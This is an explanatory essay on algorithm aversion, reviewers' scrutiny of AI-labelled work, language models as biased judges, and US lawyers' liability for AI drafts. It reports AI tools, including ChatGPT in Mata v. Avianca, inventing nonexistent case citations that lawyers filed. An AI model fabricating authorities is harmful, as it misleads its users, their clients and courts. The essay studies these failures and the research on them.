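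*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an overall average of −0.21, where negative values indicate aversion to AI. People reacted worst to robots and less badly to AI assistants and plain algorithms. They objected more to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies. It also shrank over time, especially in judgments of competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. Zehnle and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the resistance reported in the literature comes from how researchers studied it.

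*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, examines when people prefer AI to humans. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the team pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. For each task, coders rated how capable people think AI is compared with humans and how much the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in forecasting a product's sales. They resisted it for diagnosing skin cancer, where AI performs at least as well as people, because they wanted someone to consider their individual case.

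The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis in several ways, for instance without outliers or with only the better-designed studies. The pattern holds each time, although the effect sizes vary.

| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | Range of d across three repeat analyses |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| High | High | −0.43 to −0.36 |
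| Low | High | −0.44 to −0.36 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 to −0.47 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. In one of the repeat analyses, the researchers estimate that 80% of comparable studies of high-capability, impersonal tasks would find a d between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find aversion even though the theory predicts appreciation for these tasks.

Looking up a limitation period seems impersonal, so the theory predicts that a partner who thinks the AI assistant is good at legal research will welcome its help. Her client may see the task as personal, because the claim is his. MIT Sloan makes a similar point about recruitment, where a recruiter may see sorting CVs as routine while the applicants see it as personal. Two people can want different standards for the same tool even if both judge its accuracy correctly.

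Neither meta-analysis settles what happens after a mistake. Qin and colleagues tested moderators ranging from the type of AI to a country's unemployment rate, but not whether participants had seen the AI err. The near-zero aversion in recent studies is encouraging for anyone introducing a new tool, but it does not show that people will forgive the tool's mistakes as readily as an associate's.

### Explanations for the harsher reaction

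In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This contradicts one possible reading of the common explanation that people expect machines to be perfect. On that reading, people choose a human in the hope of a perfect answer because they think an algorithm is reliably good but never exactly right. Even among people in the larger airline study who thought the model more likely to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

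It could also mean that people expect so much of a machine that ordinary errors shock them. Some evidence supports this. Participants with no experience of the airline task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and would have managed about 2. After seeing both sets of forecasts, people expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. Both expectations roughly halved, but the drop was larger for the model, at about 14 states compared with 8. In the smaller airline study, however, participants who had seen the model said on average that it had done about as well as they expected, which is hard to reconcile with shock.

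Disappointment also doesn't fully explain how people bet. In the larger study, people who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed that the model's forecasts were off by 6.5 ranks on average and their own by 8.3. They overestimated the model's error, which was about 4.4 ranks, but on average they still thought it more accurate than themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

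Another explanation is that people think machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Participants in these studies rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But this was a poor reason to choose a human forecaster in the experiment, because nobody received feedback to learn from during the ten paid forecasts. Practice had not helped much either. In the second study, where all 206 participants saw their own errors and the model's, their forecasts were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards.

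*Preventing algorithm aversion* describes a more direct test of the belief about learning. In five studies with 1,167 participants, some people saw an algorithm labeled as learning, meaning that its predictions became more precise over time. They relied on it more in financial and healthcare tasks than people who saw one without the label. This shows that the belief affects reliance, though not that it caused the aversion in the earlier experiments.

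However, people aren't always more forgiving of an algorithm that can learn. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how consumers react when an algorithm's error harms people or embarrasses a company. Consumers were less forgiving of the brand when the algorithm used machine learning or seemed more human. The two findings concern different reactions. People may be happier to use a system that learns and also angrier at its owner when it fails.

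People may also read a machine's error as a sign of a general fault. In the larger airline study, seeing the model perform made participants think it more likely to make a really bad estimate, raising their average rating from 3.8 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people are quicker to judge a model bad from small errors than to judge a human bad from larger ones.

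A reviewer without any bias against machines can reasonably lose more trust in an AI assistant than in a person after the same mistake, because she may know less about the assistant. Suppose a partner thinks there is an 80% chance that a new AI assistant is sound and gets 4% of memos wrong, and a 20% chance that it is unsuited to her work and gets 30% wrong. She is surer about a first-year associate, and thinks there is a 95% chance that the associate is typical and gets 10% wrong, and a 5% chance that the associate gets 30% wrong. The partner then finds one mistake from each. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her expected error rate should rise from about 9% to 21% for the assistant, but only from 11% to 13% for the associate.

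By the same calculation, she should trust the AI assistant again if its next 20 memos are correct, because her expected error rate for it should then fall to just over 4%, well below the associate's. But she will only see those memos if she keeps using the tool. An associate who makes a mistake keeps their job and gets another chance to show that it was unusual, while a firm can drop software immediately. An early, reasonable loss of trust can then become permanent because nobody collects the evidence that would correct it.

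This defence is weak for the participants in the original experiments, because they had seen 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers. Those who saw both forecasters could also compare the errors directly. The participants therefore had much less need to guess from a single mistake whether the model was sound.

The harsher reaction may also come partly from convention. If a firm has always relied on associates, a partner who gets a bad memo from software has to explain why they used it, but would not have to explain using an associate. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) explored the role of conventionality in two studies with 1,199 people. If convention matters, the penalty for AI errors should shrink as AI drafts become ordinary. The decline in aversion that Zehnle and colleagues report would fit this,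 but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the tools got better.

### Corrections, updates and apologies

The statistical model in the original studies never changed, but a firm's AI assistant may receive new instructions or a new model from its supplier after a mistake. How much such a change should restore trust depends on why people lost it.

If the partner expected perfection, a correction will not help much, because it fixes one answer but also confirms that errors occur. Giving her a published error rate before she starts would probably help more, because she would then expect some mistakes.

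If she thinks the tool can't learn, showing her a correction should address that doubt, provided the correction lasts. But the software may not follow the new instruction next time, as with the corrections that coding tools store as notes. In that case, labelling the tool as able to learn would increase her reliance on it without improving the work. The firm could check whether the correction lasted by asking the tool the same question a week later, in several different wordings.

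If she suspects a general fault, she needs to know what caused the error. If she learns, for example, that the assistant confused contracts for services with contracts for goods, she knows where else to look. A new underlying model may remove the fault, but it also makes the assistant's old record count for less. A mistake in the first week after an update is therefore more concerning than the same mistake after a year of good work from one version.

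Apologising is an easier response, and AI products already do it readily. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of academic research, describes two experiments in which people judged a person's weight or attractiveness from a picture, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made a large error and in most cases apologised. Reliance, measured as the weight people gave to the advice, fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. People's stated confidence showed no such significant difference. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence.

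At least in the weight task, it worked better for the AI to blame something outside itself, such as a lack of similar images in the information fed into it. Admitting that the tool did not yet support some feature of the image, with a hint of future improvement, worked less well. OwnYourAI suggests that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so they discount its promises to improve. But the two messages are nearly the same in substance, because missing training images are also a limitation of the tool, and the next unusual picture could cause the same error. A firm that adopted the more effective wording would get its staff to rely on the tool again without giving them any better reason to.

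Explaining an AI's failure seems to affect people's behaviour more than human-like responses do. In an online experiment reported by TU Dortmund, 261 people used a conversational AI that failed. Human-like responses and explanations restored their stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation. Together with the apology experiments, this is a reason to be careful with surveys of trust, because a partner can say she trusts the tool as much as before while sending her limitation questions to an associate.

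### When the judge is a language model

Firms increasingly use AI to review work as well as to draft it, so an AI reviewer's biases can affect the standard applied to errors. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted the experiments on people for language models. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight gave the human expert higher ratings on average.

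The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half of the trials. An unbiased judge would bet on the algorithm half the time. For forecasts of student performance, the models bet on it in about 70% of trials. Most of them were much better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm, so they often bet against the human expert when the expert had the better record.

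Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models were much better at choosing the stronger predictor. Their bets favored algorithms less than before, and the remaining preference was no longer quite statistically significant. Their stated preferences, however, had shifted toward algorithms. The average gap in trust was close to zero, but the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse.

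Both companies have since released several newer models, so the leaning, which changed direction in 18 months, may have changed again. The tests also used short lists of predictions, which are much easier to score than a legal memo. A firm that uses an AI reviewer can check for this leaning by submitting its own memos twice, once under an associate's name and once as the AI assistant's, and comparing the corrections.

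## How closely reviewers check work labelled as AI

The experiments on algorithm aversion measured whether people would use a machine's answer, not how many of its mistakes they would find. A partner who prefers a person's answer to an algorithm's may still approve an AI-written memo without reading it closely. To measure scrutiny, researchers can plant errors in a piece of work, label it as AI-written for some reviewers and human-written for others, and count how many errors each group catches or corrects.

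### A tool, an "AI employee" and a recent hire

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, ran an experiment close to the case of the partner's two memos. They recruited managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance whose jobs include reviewing documents. Each had 20 minutes to check five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for the HR group and budget documents for the finance group. The final analysis covers 813 people.

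About a third of the managers, chosen at random, read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had joined their team six months earlier and reported to them. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human who had also joined six months earlier, from a similar role at another company, and reported to them. Alex was therefore more experienced than a trainee, but much closer to a junior than the experts and strangers in most research on trust in algorithms.

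Wiles and colleagues gave each manager an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the catch rate, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and her precision is 8/12, or 0.67. The F1 score is twice the product of recall and precision, divided by their sum, or 0.50 here. A manager who flags every line has high recall but low precision, and one who flags only a single obvious error has high precision but low recall, so both get low F1 scores.

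On average, the labels made no significant difference to how well managers checked the drafts, so as a group they showed no sign of a double standard for or against AI. Managers who thought an AI tool had produced the drafts scored 0.481, and the scores for ALEX-3 and Alex were within 0.003 of that. Based on the published margins of error, the true average difference between ALEX-3 and the tool is probably at most about 0.04 in either direction. Managers found only about 41% of the errors under every label.

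However, scrutiny also includes how much time a reviewer chooses to spend, and these managers had a fixed 20 minutes and knew their task was to review the documents. A partner who reads an associate's memo for half an hour but skims the AI assistant's in three minutes could look even-handed in such a test. Some managers had also forgotten the label or never noticed it. When asked who had written the drafts, 76% of the tool group, 89% of the ALEX-3 group and 74% of the Alex group answered correctly. The label could have a larger effect in an office where everyone knows which drafts come from software.

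The labels did affect how managers wanted to treat the author, even though the drafts contained the same errors. About 66% of those who read about the human Alex would give such an assistant at least some authority to make decisions alone, compared with 48% for ALEX-3 and 42% for the AI tool. Managers were also more willing to coach Alex (92%) than ALEX-3 (87%) or the tool (84%). Giving Alex more autonomy might be reasonable if a person would learn from coaching, but managers saw no evidence in the experiment that Alex would improve faster than ALEX-3.

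### Firms that list AI agents on the org chart

Before the experiment, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, including those who later took part. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager at a firm that named its agent Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

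The ALEX-3 label did have an effect among managers at firms with AI on the org chart. The table gives the result for the AI-tool label, then the difference from that result under each of the other labels.

| Outcome | AI tool | Change for ALEX-3 | Change for Alex (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, all managers | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F1 score, firms with AI on the chart | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
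| Asked for further review, all managers | 46% | +3 points | −1 point |
| Asked for further review, firms with AI on the chart | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability managers gave themselves, all managers | 59% | −2 points | −3 points |
| Accountability managers gave themselves, firms with AI on the chart | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |

At these firms, the ALEX-3 label lowered the F1 score by 0.069, or about 16%, and the catch rate from 37% to about 30%. The human label produced no such fall. Managers also assigned about 8 percentage points more of the accountability to the AI system when they thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts. Yet in the earlier survey, 66% of managers at firms with AI on the chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere.

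In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the effect by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe Steve made it. Managers may also assume that their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. That assumption can be reasonable if the organisation tests its agents before putting them on the organisation chart. But organisations also vet the people they hire, and the managers at these firms did not check Alex's drafts any less well.

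The popular accounts of the experiment mostly leave out the average result. BCG, the consulting firm where Wiles's co-authors work, summarises a magazine article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, as showing that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the AI was framed as an employee, without mentioning that the fall occurred only in a subgroup. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) gives the same 18% as if it applied to everyone, and *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes the fall as an effect on the whole group. Most managers in the experiment worked at firms where the label had no clear effect on the errors they caught, but readers of these accounts would conclude that calling software an employee makes any manager less careful.

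The figure has barely changed between versions of the paper. The March 2026 draft gives a fall of 16%, as does the July version, according to Human Resources Director. Heil (2026) gives 17% in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version. The 18% may refer to the catch rate rather than the F1 score, since the catch rate fell by about 19% in the March draft.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

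A finding that appears only in a subgroup needs more caution than one that holds for everyone, because researchers can divide any sample in many ways and some divisions will show a difference by chance. Heil reports that Wiles and colleagues had not registered this division in advance as their main one, though they had a theoretical reason for it, which was that "AI employee" means more to people whose employer uses the idea. They also divided the sample by the managers' own AI use, by industry and by firm size, and none of these divisions showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that listing AI on the chart merely stands in for enthusiasm about AI or for working at a large firm.

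The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the final sample worked at firms with AI on the chart, only about 60 of them read each label. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a study would need about 140 per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size in the F1 score. Significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the effect. The evidence that the ALEX-3 label had a different effect at firms with AI on the chart is strongest for requests for further review (p ≈ 0.004), moderate for the F1 score (p ≈ 0.03), and weak for accountability, where the differences are not significant at the 5% level.

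The results for the human label are another reason for caution. Wiles and colleagues had no strong reason to expect managers at firms with AI on the chart to react differently to a human author. In the published estimates, the human label raised the F1 score by 0.052 at these firms and lowered it by 0.014 elsewhere. That difference is almost as large as the one for ALEX-3, but in the opposite direction. Either these managers check a person's work more carefully, or differences of this size can appear by chance.

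Even if the effect is real, putting an AI agent on the chart may not have caused it. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but not which firms had AI on the chart. Respondents at those firms were more often ordinary managers rather than directors or executives (43% compared with 30%), and the robustness checks don't cover seniority. The subgroup result is a good reason to run a larger experiment at such firms, but not yet enough to warn every company that giving its software a job title will reduce its reviewers' accuracy by a sixth.

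### Whether asking for another review is passing the buck

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers who asked for further review were "passing the buck". According to Heil, the later version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect and suggests that another review protects managers by creating a record that they did not sign off alone.

The incentives in the experiment suggest a kinder interpretation. When asking for another reviewer was free, 97% of the tool group asked for one, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the question with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for further review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers at firms with AI on the chart caught well under half on average, so most of them should have asked. The ALEX-3 label made their decisions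 match their actual performance more closely.

This doesn't show that the managers knew they had done badly. When most people catch fewer than half of the errors, anyone who asks for review more often will make the right choice more often, even without insight into their own work. The label did not make managers' requests for review match their assessments of their own performance any more closely. The researchers also didn't follow the documents to the next reviewer, so the experiment can't show whether the extra reviews would have found what the managers missed.

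### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

The clearest evidence that professionals correct AI's work less than a person's comes from a study of teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. All were shown which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. They then gave their own mark.

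The proposed mark was always wrong by three points. For about half the teachers, it was too harsh, because four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. For the rest, it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark under the human label and 1.58 points under the AI label. After adjusting for characteristics such as subject, location and experience, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%, so the size of the effect depends partly on the adjustment. A difference of 0.30 points would result if one extra teacher in ten left the proposed 5 unchanged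 instead of raising it to 8.

When the mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, and the difference was not significant. But this estimate was much less precise than the one for harsh marks, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes a difference as large as the one found there. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together.

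In a legal memo written by AI, giving a client six years to sue when he has only four is a lenient error, and wrongly treating his claim as expired is a harsh one. If lawyers behave like the Greek teachers, a partner would be more likely to let the harsh error through when it came from the AI assistant. The client would give up a good claim, and probably nobody would discover the mistake. But this is a guess about lawyers, because a limitation period is much harder to check than a list of right and wrong answers.

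The human in the experiment was also a colleague, not a junior. Teachers may hesitate to overrule an equal but feel free to correct a student teacher, whose marks they would expect to check. If so, the difference between an AI and a junior would be larger than 22%.

### Why teachers left the AI's mark in place

After marking the exercise, teachers rated the source of the proposed mark on intent, ability, fairness, responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect is explained by each belief about the source. It multiplies the label's effect on the belief by the belief's association with the outcome. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the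 beliefs overlap. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers accept a strict AI mark when they see the system as competent and accountable.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers randomly assigned the label but not the beliefs, and they call the analysis only suggestive. Because teachers gave the ratings after marking, those who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated its source more highly to justify their decision.

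The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that teachers left the mark in place because the AI label made its source seem more able. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. Researchers could test the role of perceived ability directly by telling some teachers that the grader had a good record and others that it had a poor one.

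The effect for harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was small and not significant among older teachers and those less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, these results give firms no reason to assume that the staff who are keenest on AI will review its work best.

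### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and so miss its errors. It can affect people who are able to do the task themselves. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue from patients with an invented disease. They only had to judge whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI offered suggestions, some of them systematically wrong.

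In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its bad suggestions than telling them the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about AI errors and bias made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias in their own later decisions. But a warning did not remove the problem, because in the third experiment people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

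A firm could easily apply this by printing the AI assistant's measured error rate, rather than its accuracy, at the top of each draft. But the evidence that this wording matters is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people relied less on an AI after learning how accurate it was, whichever way the researchers phrased the figure.

These tissue experiments do not show a double standard, because nobody received the same suggestions from a human. People may follow any suggestion put in front of them. In the Greek experiment, teachers were 1.38 points away from the fair mark even when the harsh suggestion came from a colleague, so most of the gap under the AI label had nothing to do with AI. A partner probably has nearly as much reason to worry about approving her associates' mistakes as the AI assistant's.

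### Distrusting AI in general and correcting it less

The Greek teachers were unenthusiastic about AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Yet they left more of the error uncorrected when the AI had marked too harshly than when the colleague had.

These attitudes can coexist because a general opinion of AI may give a reviewer no reason to doubt a particular result. About three in four of the teachers' written comments that expressed reservations concerned moral or ethical matters, particularly AI's inability to consider a student's circumstances, such as illness or a difficult home. The experiment's exercise came with a list of right and wrong answers and no such circumstances. A teacher could strongly oppose AI grading in schools without objecting to this 5. Similarly, a partner who thinks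 AI should never advise a grieving client may hardly question its calculation of a filing deadline.

Algorithm aversion after a mistake requires the reviewer to notice the mistake. In the classic experiments, the researchers showed participants the right answers, so participants did not have to find the mistakes themselves. A reviewer can therefore judge the errors she finds in AI work harshly and still miss more errors there than in human work.

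A reviewer may also check less because she feels less responsible. Wiles told *Human Resources Director* that managers don't necessarily think the AI employee's work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job". In the experiment, managers shifted some accountability to ALEX-3, which fits this explanation, although this is one of the weaker results. It also reflects only how managers felt, and the law can still hold them responsible.

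Checking less can even be sensible for the reviewer when it is bad for the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the personal burden of checking against the benefit, while the institution judges the worker by results. Such a worker can check too little without any psychological bias. In the model, tiny differences in people's ability to verify AI output can lead to completely different behaviour, because they can change whether checking is worthwhile for the worker.

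Suppose a partner takes 30 minutes to check a memo, and a serious error that gets through takes her 10 hours to deal with. If 10% of associate memos contain such an error and she would catch 80% of them, each check saves her 48 minutes of later work on average, more than the 30 it takes. If 4% of AI memos contain one and she would catch only half, each check saves her 12 minutes, so she is better off skipping it. But if an error that gets through takes the firm and its clients 100 hours in total, checking the AI memo saves them two hours on average. The partner may skip the check partly because the AI's errors are hard to find, which is also when a low error rate is least reassuring.

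### Differences that remain without a label

Experiments that change only the label on identical work don't measure the effect of differences between AI and human writing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) provides some evidence of that effect. In its experiment, researchers edited abstracts for scientific papers. When they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable on average (73.0 compared with 67.9).

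Reviewers may have been right to make fewer edits if the AI abstracts were better. But a readable draft can contain a wrong limitation period as easily as a clumsy one, and it gives the reader fewer reasons to slow down, so removing the author's name from every draft would not guarantee equal scrutiny. To measure how closely its partners check, a firm could plant the same errors in drafts from associates and from the AI assistant, compare how many the partners find, and remove the rest before anything reaches a client.

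## Responsibility for mistakes in legal work

If a partner misses a mistake in a draft and the work reaches a client or a court, somebody has to take responsibility for it. Managers in the ALEX-3 experiment shifted some of the accountability to the software, but a judge can't fine software. In the United States, three professional conduct rules and one rule of court procedure, all older than AI drafting, largely determine who is responsible.

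### The duties of partners, associates and paralegals

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of US lawyers, publishes model conduct rules that states adopt with changes. *Rule 5.1* covers the supervision of other lawyers. Partners must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and a direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that her associate does. The supervisor does not automatically share the blame for an associate's breach, but she is responsible if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it while there was still time to avoid or limit the harm and took no reasonable action.

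A partner has therefore probably not broken Rule 5.1 if they review the limitation memo with reasonable care but fail to notice that the time limit is wrong, although the client may sue the firm for negligence.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer*, the state's version of the model rule, requires an associate to follow the conduct rules even when acting on someone else's instructions. She doesn't break those rules by following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, such as whether two clients' interests conflict. If the question has only one reasonable answer, she and the supervisor are equally responsible. For example, an associate who knows that a brief cites a nonexistent case can't defend herself by saying that the partner told her to file it.

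Under Rule 5.3, lawyers have much the same duties when they supervise paralegals and other non-lawyers. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires the supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the non-lawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure instead concerns the document. A lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal trial court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a nonfrivolous case for changing the law. According to the *Sanctions Order* of June 2026 from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done when signing, so honest belief alone is no defence. The same test applies whoever wrote the draft.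 Rule 11 doesn't cover the partner's limitation memo while it stays inside the firm, but does once she files a brief that relies on it.

### Where an AI assistant fits

Rule 5.3 seems the natural rule to apply to an AI assistant. In 2012 the ABA changed its title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which made it easier to apply to outside services. But the rule is still about a person's conduct. An AI assistant holds no licence and owes no duty to a court, and no disciplinary body can suspend it. A firm can stop using it, but that prospect does not make it more careful, as the prospect of being fired might make a paralegal.

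Treating the AI assistant as a paralegal could reduce the partner's responsibility for its mistakes. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3*, a lawyer answers for a non-lawyer's particular act only if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage. A partner who did not know that the software had invented a case would meet none of these conditions, and would only have to show that her supervision was reasonable. But if the AI assistant counts as a tool, the invented case is her own mistake, and she must answer for it under the rules on competence and candour towards the court.

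The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first ethics opinion on generative AI, mostly treats AI as a tool. It applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 mainly to the people who use the software, so managers have to set policies and supervisors have to see that staff follow them. The lawyer using the tool has to understand what it can and can't do and verify its output. According to *From Process to Evidence*, the opinion lets her verify less when earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A partner does something similar when she reads a trusted associate's work more quickly. But the associate also has a licence to protect and her own duty to get the law right, so two people have a professional reason to check her brief, while there may be only one for an AI draft.

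Courts have seen little need for special rules for AI. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, noted in *Fletcher v. Experian* that it had considered and rejected a rule on generative AI. It instead reminded lawyers that they must review all their filings for accuracy. Formally, then, a brief has to meet the same standard whether an associate, a paralegal or software drafted it.

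### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known test of that standard was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case in which a man sued an airline over an injury. One of the claimant's lawyers asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and a colleague signed the brief without reading them. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, because ChatGPT had made them up. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

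He begins his opinion by saying that good lawyers properly get help from junior lawyers, law students and research databases, and that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool as well. But the lawyers who file the document remain responsible for its accuracy. On this view, the two lawyers would have been just as wrong to file a student's research unread.

The fine was also largely for the lawyer's conduct after the court had questioned the cases. The US District Court for the District of Delaware later wrote that the lawyer had "continued to stand by the fake opinions". Castel wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted the truth.

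Other judges have been lenient with lawyers who corrected their mistakes promptly. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports on a California lawyer whose opponent accused her of citing a case that AI had invented. She quickly corrected the brief and assured the court that her firm had acted to prevent a repeat. The magistrate judge did not sanction her for the citation, but did sanction her and her client for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

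### When several lawyers sign

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the legal fee dispute that led to the Mississippi order of June 2026, two lawyers on each side signed papers citing cases that did not exist, but for different reasons. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had drafted the papers with AI, and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, had sponsored her appearance in the court. Neither local lawyer had checked the citations or knew that the lawyer they had sponsored was using AI.

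The claimant's lead lawyer ran her own practice in Louisiana and had no AI policy. She told the court she hadn't known AI could invent cases, and the judge did not believe her. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software. According to the judge, she ignored the policy and knew the software wasn't designed to cover Mississippi law.

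The judge held that all four had broken Rule 11. She fined the Louisiana lawyer $2,500 and the Texas lawyer $3,500, and barred both from taking cases in that court for two years. The local lawyers paid $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case and referred them for discipline.

The conduct of the city's two lawyers allows a rough comparison between trusting software and trusting a colleague. The partner took citations from the software and didn't check them. Her local counsel let her add his signature to filings he hadn't read. Both certified the same invented cases, but the judge found that she had acted in bad faith and that he had only been careless. One reason the judge gave for the difference was that the local counsel hadn't used AI.

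Factors other than a double standard could explain this difference. The partner wrote the filings, broke her firm's own policy and used a tool she knew was built for other states. Her colleague relied on a licensed lawyer who had her own duty to check the work, while the partner relied on software that had no such duty. A better test would compare the partner with one who copied invented cases from an associate's memo. The judge also wrote that relying on unverified AI output was enough on its own to support a finding of bad faith. It is unclear whether the judge would say the same about a partner who trusted an associate's memo.

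Other courts have treated co-counsel differently. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules because a brief cited authorities invented by AI. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. The Mississippi local counsel had also accepted responsibility and reported themselves to the state bar, but they still had to pay.

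An Oregon lawyer fared much worse. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a family dispute over a winery in which an out-of-state lawyer filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotes. The court fined that lawyer $15,500 and ordered the local Oregon lawyer, who had not taken a meaningful part in the case, to pay 15% of the $94,704 in costs and fees, or about $14,200. The US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) took a middle course in a patent case. It found that all five lawyers who signed had broken Rule 11, but released one from further sanctions and punished the others according to their roles.

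The local counsel in Mississippi, Delaware and Oregon all should have checked a human colleague's work, and they paid between $0 and $14,200. Courts vary so much that a few orders can't show whether judges add a consistent penalty for using AI.

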